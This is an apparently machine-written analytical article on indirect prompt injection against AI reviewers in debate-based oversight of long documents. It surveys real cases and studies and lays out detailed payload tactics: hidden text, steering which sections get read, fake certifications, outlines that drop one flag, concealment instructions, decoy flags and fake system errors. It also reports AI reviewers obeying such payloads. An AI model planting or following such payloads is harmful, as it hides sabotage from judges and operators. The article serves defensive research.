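# Prompt injections aimed at the AI reviewer in a debate over a long document

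## Debate over a document the judge cannot read in full, and how injection enters it

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue against each other, and a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI, decides which made the better case. Debate could be used to review long documents. One AI reads the whole text, looks for passages that are harmful, false or sabotaged, and points the judge to them, while a second AI disputes its findings.

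Prompt injection is an attack on AI systems that read text from outside sources. The attacker writes an instruction into that text, and the AI follows it even though the AI's operator never gave that instruction. A document under review is also outside text, so someone who has something to hide in it can add a passage meant for the reviewing AI.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI. People can train an AI by approving or rejecting its answers, but only while they can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, a second AI could look for flaws in an answer. Its criticisms may also be wrong, so the first AI needs a chance to reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches a point simple enough for a human to settle.

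"AI safety via debate" describes debate as a game between two agents. Both receive a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning, which lowers the other's. In the paper's example, one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The judge favours Bali until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither fact would have occurred to the judge. The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument and leaves out other points about Alaska and Bali.

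The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy for both agents, and a judge weaker than either can still reach the truth. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim holds in a given setting as an empirical question, while theorists continue to study the game formally, as in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026). The claim also depends on the agents being about equally strong, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other cannot refute. Irving and colleagues expected equal strength to be easy to arrange by using the same trained model on both sides.

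Debate with opposed rewards and a judge is called "judged debate" to distinguish it from consensus debate, in which several AI agents revise their answers after seeing one another's and then combine them.

### When the judge cannot read the text

When a question involves more material than a person can take in, Irving and colleagues let the agents reveal small pieces of it as they argue, provided that nobody can fake a revealed piece. The judge needs to see some evidence directly. For example, two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin.

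Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran this kind of debate with people in every role. They wanted to know whether a judge without expertise could get the truth from experts who might not report it. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued over a difficult comprehension question, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, and the judge never read them. On each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were verbatim. On average a debate revealed 3.5% of the story. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

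*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with large language models and fixed the debate at three rounds. Its quotation tool checks whether each quotation occurs in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The tool marks matching quotations as verified and the rest with a warning, and the judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations. Verification shows only that the words are in the document, so they may still be false, or misleading without the paragraph that follows them.

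Even this limited guarantee matters a good deal. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, AI judges became less accurate, because a debater on the wrong side could lie more freely. They limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can supply checked evidence, because without it a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right.

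In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran similar debates on further texts and on tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. They describe the judge in the earlier experiments as artificially limited, since the researchers had weakened it by hiding the text. That is a fair criticism of the experiments as a model of very capable AI, but it is weaker for document review, where the judge lacks the time to read everything.

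Two features of these experiments do not carry over to the review of a suspect document. First, the judge began with two stated answers and knew what the dispute was about. A reviewer has to find and report a problem before there is anything to dispute. A report that names a passage as harmful, false or sabotaged is called a "flag". Even with the question fixed in advance, Michael and colleagues found that in 46% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater arguing for the correct answer had failed to present important evidence from the story. Second, the stories' authors had written them decades earlier for human readers and had no stake in who won the debates.

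### Prompt injection through a document

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, the form of attack relevant here. In a direct injection the attacker types to the AI, whereas in an indirect one the attacker has no access to the AI and instead places text, called the "payload", where the AI will later read it, such as in a web page, email or file. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. The harms they list include summarizing documents falsely and hiding particular facts or sources. They expected the risk to rise where users find the answer hard to verify, as with large documents.

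The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the document as one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text it processes. The operator writes a task, such as an order to search a report for sabotage, and the software joins the report to it. The model then predicts each new token from everything that came before. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that material from sources with very different levels of trust therefore passes through the same layers, with no hard barrier in the architecture between instructions and data. A sentence in section 40 of the report can influence the output by the same route as the operator's own sentence at the top.

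Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker enters a command into a form that expects a name, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this by sending commands and values separately, so that the database engine can never treat a value as a command. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), argues that language models may never have an equivalent remedy. Developers can make an attack harder by marking the document as data or training the model to give the operator's instructions priority, but the underlying system has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

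He proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy acts with someone else's authority, and an outsider who confuses the deputy can use that authority. In one of his examples, which is close to document review, a recruiter uses an AI to screen CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV to get it approved. In a debate over a document, the reviewing AI's authority is its influence over where the judge looks.

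*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) names two conditions for a successful attack. The attacker must control some of the outside data, and the payload must survive any processing before it reaches the model. Anyone who wrote or edited even one section of a report meets the first condition. The second depends on how the operator prepares the file, because a conversion step may drop hidden text and a summary may omit the payload. The model must then also follow the payload. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, which is a useful distinction in a debate. A debater that has read a payload is exposed, but it is hijacked only if it then does what the payload was written to make it do.

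### Who writes the payload and who reads it

The injection would most obviously come from an outsider, such as a supplier whose technical file is under review or one of many contributors to a shared report. This person could plant it without having written the sabotaged passage or having had access to more than one section.

The injection's author could also be an AI whose own output is under review. Irving and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a misaligned agent, Bob, constructs a long answer with bad consequences. They hope that its opponent, Alice, can warn the judge while most of the answer stays hidden. They also discuss an agent that tries to manipulate the human judge through its statements, and suggest keeping statements short and letting the opponent point out the attempt. A long answer could instead contain text that manipulates Alice. This attack is an inference from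 their example, and none of the document debates by Michael, Khan or Kenton and their colleagues tested it. The inference is a small one, because an AI that sabotages one section has the same reason as a human saboteur to keep reviewers away from it, and it may have written all the other sections too.

Authors also differ in what they know. An outsider may only suspect that some AI will read the file, while a better-informed one knows which model. The most dangerous is an adaptive attacker, who also knows the defence (that there is an opposing debater, how much the judge can read, what filters the operator runs) and revises the payload to get past it. An AI author could start with an advantage here if the operator uses the same model to write and review documents, because the writer and reader would then be copies of each other. This too is based on reasoning, not an experiment.

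*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) sorts indirect injections along nine dimensions and draws two distinctions that matter for a long document. A payload may be complete in one place or split into parts that take effect only when the AI has read them all. It may also be visible or invisible to the user in a given view of the document, so a human judge who opens section 40 on a screen may see less than the debater received.

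The participants stand in different positions towards all this:

| Participant | What it reads | When it wins | When it meets the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater | The whole document and the debate | The judge accepts its case | When it reads the section that holds it |
| Opposing debater | The whole document and the debate | The judge rejects the honest debater's case | When it reads the section that holds it |
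| Judge | The debate, the verified quotations and a few sections | Has no side | Only if a debater quotes it or the judge opens that section |

The honest debater is the reviewer, the AI whose job is to find and report what is wrong. The opposing debater need not be working with the payload's author. Its goal is to win, and a payload may help or hinder it.

Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a private scratchpad for reasoning that the judge could not see. Under that arrangement, the judge cannot distinguish a reviewer that found nothing from one that a payload stopped from reporting, because neither raises a flag.

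### Hijacked or deceived

A reviewer can misjudge a document without any injection. Suppose the sabotaged section includes a false but ordinary justification, such as a claim that engineers raised a safety limit after a series of successful tests. The reviewer weighs this as evidence and wrongly accepts it. It is still doing the operator's task, but badly. Judged debate is meant to catch such errors, because the other side can dispute the justification by quoting the test results.

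A hijacked reviewer stops doing part of its task because it follows text in the document as an instruction. It skips a section or doesn't raise a flag it otherwise would have. It may never make a claim about the section, in which case its opponent has nothing to refute.

The two are hard to tell apart because a payload does not have to look like an order. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) notes that AI agents often treat retrieved content as authoritative context for their task, so injected text can steer their reasoning through its meaning. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* adds that many payloads are harmless-looking sentences that become malicious only in the context of the task. For example, the document might falsely state that an earlier reviewer has already cleared a certain chapter. This is phrased as a factual claim, but its purpose is to get the judge to skip the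 chapter.

Such cases are easier to classify by what the reviewer does than by how the text looks. If the reviewer reads the chapter but gives the supposed clearance too much weight, it was deceived, and its reasons can be challenged. If it skips the chapter, it has followed the sentence as an instruction and was hijacked. Some cases will remain unclear because an outside observer often cannot tell whether an AI skimmed a chapter or skipped it.

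### A running example

A report has 300 sections. Section 212 contains the sabotage, such as an altered safety limit, and section 40 contains a prompt injection meant to stop the reviewer from reporting it. The judge has time to read only three sections. These numbers are made up for illustration.

A judge working alone who picked three of the 300 sections at random would have a 1% chance of opening section 212. If section 212 is flagged, the judge can open it first and use the other two picks for whatever the opposing debater brings up in reply. Whether the judge reads section 212 therefore depends almost entirely on whether it is flagged.

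An undisturbed reader finds the flaw with probability 0.9. With probability 0.2, the payload silences a reader, meaning it hijacks the reader and no flag appears. A reader therefore flags the flaw with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, since the payload must fail and the reader must find the flaw, and fails to flag it with probability 0.28.

Over 100 such reviews, the payload would silence the reader in 20. In the other 80, the reader would overlook the flaw 8 times on its own, for a total of 28 misses. Without the payload there would be 10, so a payload that works only one time in five nearly triples the rate at which the sabotage gets through.

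The calculation assumes that a silenced reader never flags section 212, and that the payload works equally often whether the flaw is easy or hard to spot. It also assumes that the reader reads section 40 before delivering its report. A reader that started from the back of the document and sent each flag to the judge immediately would have reported section 212 before reaching the payload.

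## What a payload tries to make the reviewer do

Reviewing a long document has five stages. Software extracts the text from the file, and the reviewer chooses which sections to read, assesses each passage, decides what to report and produces an answer the debate can use. A payload can interfere at any stage, and the stage largely determines whether anyone reading the debate transcript could notice. In the running example, the payload is in section 40 and the sabotage in section 212.

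| Stage | What the payload aims for | Result in the running example | Trace in the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting text | The reviewer's copy contains text that a person cannot see on the page | Section 40 looks harmless to the judge, while the reviewer receives the payload | None, unless a debater quotes the hidden text |
| Choosing sections | The reviewer skips a section or stops reading early | The reviewer never reads section 212 | None |
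| Assessing a passage | The reviewer reads the passage and accepts it as harmless | The reviewer sees the altered safety limit and finds nothing wrong with it | None if the reviewer says nothing; a reason open to dispute if it explains itself |
| Deciding what to report | The reviewer drops a flag, plays it down or adds false ones | The judge gets no flag on section 212, a mild one, or one among many | None for a dropped flag; the others are there to read |
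| Producing an answer | The reviewer refuses, breaks off or returns something unusable | The judge has no verdict on any section | A visible gap or error |

Silencing can happen at any of the three middle stages. It is the best result for someone hiding sabotage, because the judge cannot tell a silenced reviewer from one that read a clean document. Misdirection leaves a wrong claim in the transcript, such as a flag on a harmless passage, that the other side can dispute. A reviewer that returns no valid verdict makes no claim to dispute, but the operator can see that something went wrong.

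### Extracting the text

The extraction program does not follow instructions in a payload, but it does pass on text that nobody sees on the page because it is the same colour as the background or too small to read.

On 24 July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical group in a Connecticut court without a lawyer, filed a motion containing instructions in 3-point white type, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. The instructions directed any AI model processing the motion to agree with it and to work towards undoing a clerk's earlier refusal, according to the court's account, which Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes. Search Engine Journal reported that a member of the court's staff looked closer after noticing that the filings had more white space than Elliott's earlier ones. Elliott told the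 court that he had been auditing its AI systems.

The attempt failed without reaching an AI reviewer. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* explains that the state's courts do not use AI to review filings and that the judge had denied the motion after reading it on paper. On 6 August the judge withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically, so Elliott must now bring paper copies to the clerk's office. He held that the attempt deserved a sanction whether or not it worked, and cited a Brazilian labour court that had sanctioned lawyers in May 2026 for similar hidden text aimed at an AI tool that court used.

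404 Media also gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ* reports that the model ruled against the motion and, when asked about hidden instructions, replied that it had noticed and ignored them. This was one trial of one product, and a model's explanation of its own decision is weak evidence of what caused that decision.

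The judge's main objection was that hidden text is meant to influence a decision in a way the opposing party can neither see nor answer. In a debate over a document, the opposing debater can see the payload but the judge can't. If a debater quoted the hidden words, a quotation tool like the one Khan and colleagues built would mark them as verified, provided it checked them against the extracted text, but the judge wouldn't find them on the page. This is an inference, since the stories in those experiments had no hidden text.

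Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%, as containing text hidden to manipulate the screening. Their detector first finds text that is tiny, matches its background or leaves almost no ink on the page, then uses a language model to classify it as deliberate manipulation or a formatting accident. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the flagged share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

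The true share could be above or below 1%, so Zhang and colleagues' checks don't support their claim that 1% is a conservative lower bound. After inspecting a sample by hand, they estimated that 86% of the detector's findings were real, so about 280 of the 2,030 may be false alarms. They also found nothing hidden in 100 résumés that two detectors had passed as clean, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a miss rate of up to about 3%, which would be more résumés than the detector caught.

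More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instructions. They listed skills, invented work experience or repeated the job advertisement, apparently to score well with keyword-matching software. These are attempts to deceive the reader rather than hijack it. Explicit instructions made up 9.5% of the cases in one dataset and 4.3% in the other, or roughly 140 résumés in total, one in 1,400. Nobody knows whether any of them helped an applicant, because the data did not include hiring decisions and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test the payloads on working systems.

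### Choosing what to read

An AI can read a résumé, a research paper or a court motion from start to finish, and the payloads found in such files mostly target the overall verdict directly. In a report of 300 sections, the reviewer may instead work from the table of contents and open only the sections that look important. A payload in section 40 could try to steer that choice by describing section 212 as a duplicate, outside the scope of the review or another reviewer's job. If that works, the reviewer never opens section 212, and its 0.9 probability of spotting the altered limit there no longer matters.

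The debate transcript would not show this, but the operator's records might. If the reviewer requests sections one at a time, the software can log the requests, and section 212 will be missing from the log. If the software loads the entire report at once, the reviewer can skip a section without leaving any record.

A payload meant to keep a reviewer away from section 212 has to identify that section somehow, so anyone who finds the payload also learns where to look. A payload that asks for a favourable verdict on the whole report gives no such clue. This is also an inference, because none of the known cases from manuscripts, résumés, court filings and malware includes a payload that names a passage to skip.

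### Assessing a passage

At this stage the reviewer reads section 212 and wrongly accepts it, perhaps because section 40 openly states that an independent laboratory has certified every safety limit in the report. In software review, *ALIBI* (2026) found that visible comments describing code as safe led AI systems to withdraw correct vulnerability reports.

A reviewer has to judge hidden and visible payloads differently. Hiding text is itself a sign of bad intent, although some hidden text is innocent, such as the remains of a watermark. Software can find hidden text by comparing the extracted text with an image of the page, but this doesn't detect visible payloads. Engineering reports also normally include statements that someone has tested and approved a component, and these are usually true. A reviewer that trusted every such statement would be easy to fool, but ignoring them all would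 raise many false flags.

The certification in section 40 reaches the transcript only if the reviewer has to give reasons for clearing a passage. In that case, the reviewer will cite it to clear section 212, and the judge can ask to see the certificate. A reviewer that only reports problems will not mention section 212 or the certification.

Some attackers try to sway the assessment by adding a large amount of harmless text. In May 2026, the email security company Sublime Security described phishing emails that contained a hidden newsletter or a whole romance novel, according to IT Brew. The hidden text is meant to make the email as a whole look harmless to an AI filter, and it contains no instructions. One of the company's engineers said they had not seen this work, though he could imagine it working.

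*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) compared descriptive and instructive injections in made-up résumés. Both lost their advantage as more of the competing résumés carried them, and when nearly all did, the injection no longer improved any candidate's rank consistently. This offers little reassurance for document review. Applicants' injections cancel out because applicants compete for places in the same ranking, but a payload protecting section 212 has no competing payload to cancel its effect.

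### Deciding what to report

A reviewer can recognise a problem and still leave it out of the review. Most known payloads in academic papers are meant to cause something like this, since they are instructions to write a favourable review regardless of the AI's own assessment of the paper.

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a public server where scientists post papers, often before peer review. Lin (2026), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched the server for typical phrases on 7 July 2025, found 18 such manuscripts and sorted their prompts into four types. Ten were requests for a positive review, two of which also included an instruction not to point out anything negative. Three were requests to recommend acceptance, and two combined both requests. The last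 three were detailed outlines of the review, with four strengths to praise and a short list of trivial weaknesses.

The detailed outline would do the most damage in a debate over a document. A reviewer that followed one might flag a formatting error in section 17 and an unclear sentence in section 95 but leave out section 212, which combines silencing with misdirection. The minor flags would make the review look careful and the reviewer look willing to criticise, so the judge would be less likely to suspect that a flag is missing.

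Lin presents his count as a minimum. His search covered only public versions of papers, and an author could hide a prompt in the copy sent to a journal and remove it before posting the paper. Several prompts were identical or nearly so, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. The Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, in *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*, traces the practice to a November 2024 social media post in which an Nvidia researcher suggested it as protection against harsh AI reviews.

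Some authors defended the prompts as traps for reviewers who use AI against the rules. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) describes traps that conference organisers have since planted for such reviewers, which are designed to elicit telltale phrases and do not favour the paper. Lin likewise objects to the authors' defence because a real trap does not need to include a request for praise.

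Nobody has shown that any of the 18 prompts changed a decision about a paper. Experiments such as *Publish to Perish* (2025) have tested whether prompts of this kind can work, not whether these 18 did. In Lin's informal test, hidden prompts had no effect when he explicitly asked the model for a negative review or for critical comments. That is mildly encouraging for debate, where the honest debater's job is to criticize. However, the people who wrote those prompts expected an ordinary request for a review, and someone who knew that the reviewer was looking for sabotage would write a different payload.

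When Lin searched in July 2025, he found no hidden prompts in published, peer-reviewed papers. On 19 November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported one in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, whose publisher, Taylor & Francis, has retracted the paper. The prompt was in the data availability statement. According to the retraction notice quoted in Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, the authors confirmed that they had hidden it in the revised version of the manuscript. Its effect is unknown, because human reviewers could have approved the paper without it. The timing matters for any document that goes through several drafts, because a check of the first draft would have found nothing.

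Retraction Watch also describes a preprint in which Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found a prompt inside a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The instruction was to write a balanced but ultimately favourable review, which would contain some criticism and so attract less suspicion than pure praise. The preprint was on SSRN, a server where Lin's search had found nothing, and the journal version does not contain the prompt. Again, there is no evidence that it influenced anyone.

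Malware authors have tried the same thing on AI scanners. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) analysed a program uploaded in early June 2025 to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service. The program contained text telling any AI that examined it to drop its instructions and say it had found no malware. In the only tests on record, Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis. The program looked unfinished, and Check Point Research could only guess why its author had included the text.

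A payload may also instruct the reviewer not to report it. According to Search Engine Journal, in July 2026 Ya'el Courtney, a researcher at Stanford, found hidden prompts in several applications for a laboratory job, and some of the prompts included an instruction not to reveal them. A reviewer that obeyed such a payload in section 40 would flag neither the sabotage nor the payload. Failing to flag the payload is serious because that flag would have given the judge a reason to distrust the reviewer's silence about everything else.

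False flags work differently, by using up the judge's time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reviewer flags section 212 but the payload has led it to also flag eleven harmless sections. A judge who can read three sections and has no way to rank the twelve flags has a 25% chance of opening section 212, compared with near certainty if it were the only flag. A payload can therefore defeat a review without suppressing anything. It does less harm if it only gets the reviewer to play the problem down, perhaps by calling the altered limit a typing error, because the flag still directs the judge to the right section.

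### Producing a usable answer

The remaining option is to stop the reviewer from giving any verdict. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (June 2026) describes a malicious program for Apple computers that contains 38 fake system messages. They appear to come from the software that runs the AI analyst, and they report an expired session, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures. An AI that believes them may abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue without being ordered to. Other messages warn of security flaws that do not exist, which could also produce false findings. SentinelLABS believes with high confidence that the program belongs to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea. It inferred the purpose of the messages from the file and reports no case of them stopping an AI analyst, so their effect is unknown.

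Search Engine Journal reports that Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin used text hidden in research papers to get ChatGPT and Gemini to refuse the review more than 98% of the time.

In the running example, the reviewer would return an error message or a refusal, and the effect would depend on the operator's rules. If the operator treats a missing answer as "no objections", the attacker gets the same result as silencing with less effort, because the payload doesn't have to influence the reviewer's judgement. If the operator treats it as an unfinished review and sends the report to another reader, the attacker has drawn attention to the file.

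Even a careful operator may not suspect an attack, because long files also cause failures without one. Zhang and colleagues' second detector, which compared each résumé's extracted text with images of its pages, often timed out on résumés of more than 20 pages. An operator who sees such failures every day will probably run the review again with the payload still in the file.

A partial answer is harder to notice than a refusal. If the reviewer stops after section 200 and delivers its flags in the usual format, the report looks complete to the judge. The gap is visible only if the operator requires an entry for every section, including those where the reviewer found nothing.

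## How often a single AI reviewer is misled

Researchers have tested how easily payloads mislead AI reviewers mainly on scientific papers and computer code. The experiments on papers usually measure whether a payload changes the AI's score. Those on code measure whether the AI still reports a flaw the researchers know about, which is closer to the honest debater's job of flagging sabotage. Nearly all of these experiments use a single AI reviewer, with no opposing debater or judge. The payloads' success rates range from almost zero to 100%, depending on the model, what the payload asks for and how the researchers define success.

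### Changing a paper's score

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Keuper told each model that the conference accepts fewer than 25% of papers and asked for strengths, weaknesses and an overall rating. Keuper then compared reviews of papers with no payload, a payload asking for praise and high scores, and a payload asking for criticism and low scores. The table shows how many papers each model rated as borderline acceptable or better. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time.

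| Model | No payload | Payload asking for high scores | Payload asking for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12% | 14% | 17% |
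| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Keuper concludes that very simple payloads can decide the outcome of a review. However, the favourable payload had less effect than the figures of 99% and 100% suggest, because most of these models accepted nearly everything without it. Mistral Medium's acceptance rate was already 99%, so the payload could raise it by only one percentage point. Keuper states in the abstract that many models have acceptance rates above 95% without a payload, but in the detailed results only two of the ten exceed that figure and two more reach 94%. The best evidence comes from GPT-5-mini, whose acceptance rate rose from 54%, not far from the human reviewers' rate, to 100%.

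The hostile payload better tests how far an attacker can control these models, because it works against their leniency. Five of them went from accepting most papers to accepting none. In a debate over a document, the equivalent would be misdirection, where the honest debater condemns sound passages. A model that can be misdirected this way wouldn't necessarily fail to report a bad passage.

The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models barely reacted to either payload. This may not mean they are more secure, because they also failed to follow the legitimate instructions. Between 56% and 70% of their ratings were numbers that the review form does not allow, such as 4. Keuper speculates that models that follow instructions precisely are easier to manipulate. If so, an operator who chooses a model for its reliability may end up with one that is more vulnerable to injections.

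Simple payloads do not always work. *Publish to Perish* began with a pilot in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reviewed two rejected papers, each five times with a payload and five times without it. The payload, copied from a real manuscript, asked for a positive review without criticism. With it, the average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the model still listed weaknesses in both. In a later test on the same two papers, five prompts from real manuscripts had no measurable effect on the ratings.

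The researchers then wrote stronger payloads and tried them on 26 rejected papers. Four academics supplied the kind of request they would type to have an AI write their review. GPT-4o reviewed every paper ten times for each combination of request and payload. Without a payload, it gave the papers an average score of 7.93. Two payloads asking for a favourable review raised the average to 9.79 and 9.01. Another payload, meant to stop the model from writing any review, worked every time.

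The evidence that favourable payloads work on commercial systems comes mostly from one system, because the researchers tested the others on only two papers. On those papers, payloads with the same two aims raised the scores given by OpenAI's o3 from 6.40 to 9.39 and 8.22, and those given by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 7.23 to 7.78 and 8.19. The payload meant to prevent a review stopped o3 every time but Gemini only 35% of the time. Because of usage limits, the researchers tried only that payload on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which produced no review in 40 attempts.

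*Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (Torrielli, 2025) describes a larger experiment, in which Torrielli and his colleagues uploaded 100 computer science papers containing hidden instructions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their ordinary web pages. Over 5,600 trials, ChatGPT followed the instructions 78% of the time and Gemini 86%. Instructions to praise the paper worked in 93% of trials on ChatGPT and 86% on Gemini. Instructions to criticize it harshly worked in 53% and 79%, and instructions to refuse to review it worked in 80% and 90%. Search Engine Journal reported a figure above 98% for refusals in the same team's work, so the two accounts may refer to different conditions of the experiment.

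The 93% is hard to interpret without knowing how often ChatGPT writes enthusiastic reviews when there is no payload. Torrielli compares the tone of the manipulated reviews with that of human reviews. But a model that gives rejected papers 8 out of 10 would often praise papers without a payload. It is much less likely to write harsh reviews without one, so the 53% and 79% are better indications of how often a payload worked.

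A payload's language can matter too. In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) took 484 papers accepted by a leading conference and added a payload asking for rejection and a low score. They tested one model, Meta's Llama 3, and gave it only the first 6,000 characters of each paper. The English payload lowered the score by an average of 6.16 points out of 10, the Japanese by 5.20, the Chinese by 4.20 and the Arabic by only 0.05.

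The average change under the Arabic payload is small because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The payload made the decision harsher for 20% of the papers and changed it in some way for 37%. Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model follows instructions less reliably in Arabic because developers train mostly on English. They tested only one open model, with machine-translated payloads, so an operator could not assume that an Arabic payload is harmless to other models.

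### Why a higher score is weak evidence of a missing flag

A judge in a debate over a document acts on the specific problems a reviewer flags and has little use for an overall score. A payload could raise the score but leave every criticism in the review, so the judge would still know where to look. It could also remove the one criticism that matters without changing the score. None of the experiments above tested whether the review mentioned a known error planted in the paper. In the multilingual experiment, the model returned only a score and a decision, so there were no criticisms to examine.

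Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from two conferences. It rated them 6.86 on average, compared with 5.70 from human reviewers. A payload asking for a positive review without criticism raised GPT-5-mini's average to 7.21 but hardly changed its criticisms. Zhu and colleagues sorted the criticisms into eight themes, such as clarity or quality of experiments, and compared how often each appeared. On their measure of difference, where 0 means identical, the reviews with and without the payload were 0.001 apart for weaknesses, while human reviews and ordinary GPT-5-mini reviews were 0.043 apart.

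So a payload can change the score without changing the findings. But the comparison of themes is coarse. If a reviewer replaced its most serious criticism of an experiment with a trivial one, the theme would stay the same and the comparison would miss the change. This matters because an attacker who wants to hide a problem in section 212 needs to remove only one finding.

A narrower payload had more effect on the criticisms. When the payload was an instruction to mention only one weakness, GPT-5-mini complied in 30% of reviews and GPT-4o-mini, an older model, in up to 81%. This is the closest result to silencing in the peer-review experiments, although counting weaknesses does not show which one the model kept.

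This result can be roughly compared with the 20% silencing rate assumed in the running example. Suppose a reviewer would normally list five weaknesses, one of them serious, and the payload makes it keep only one, chosen at random, in 30% of reviews. The serious weakness would disappear from four out of five of those reviews, or 24% of all reviews. A sensible reviewer would tend to keep the most serious weakness, so the real figure should be lower, but nobody has measured it.

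Legitimate changes to the reviewer's instructions can also move scores easily. When Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to act as the most critical member of a conference committee, the share of papers it rated 8 fell from 50% to 7%. The average rating, calculated from the published distribution, fell by about one point, nearly three times as much as the general payload had raised it. With the ordinary instructions and no payload, the model had rated 479 of 500 rejected papers as acceptable, so it was a poor reviewer even without an attack.

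*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 later models on 898 papers. Most were more generous than human reviewers, but GPT-5.4 rated papers from one conference about half a point lower than humans did. The study measured the effect of a hidden payload only on papers that had scored below 8 without it, to exclude papers that had no room to rise. It recorded softened criticism separately from higher scores. Simple payloads raised many low-scoring papers to ratings typical of accepted ones, but the effect differed greatly between model families, so an operator would have to test the particular model it intends to use.

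Telling the AI reviewer to look for faults might protect the honest debater, since hidden prompts had no effect in Lin's informal test when he asked for criticism. But his evidence is one sentence with a link to a conversation with Gemini. He does not say how many papers he tested or how often he repeated the test, or give a comparison without the hidden prompts.

One such test proves very little. If a payload works one time in five, as in the running example, a single trial will miss the effect 80% of the time, and five trials will all miss it about a third of the time. It takes 14 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing the payload work at least once. Asking the reviewer for criticism may well help, but it isn't a reliable defence. Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to examine weaknesses as carefully as strengths, and in 30% of reviews the narrower payload still cut the list of weaknesses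 to one.

### Finding a known flaw in code

Code gives a clearer test because researchers can put a particular flaw in a program and see whether the reviewer reports it. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one security flaw. He made versions of each program that differed only in their comments, which are notes for human readers that don't affect how the program runs. Some versions had no comments, some had accurate ones, and others had comments meant to hide the flaw, for example by claiming that a security team had already approved the code.

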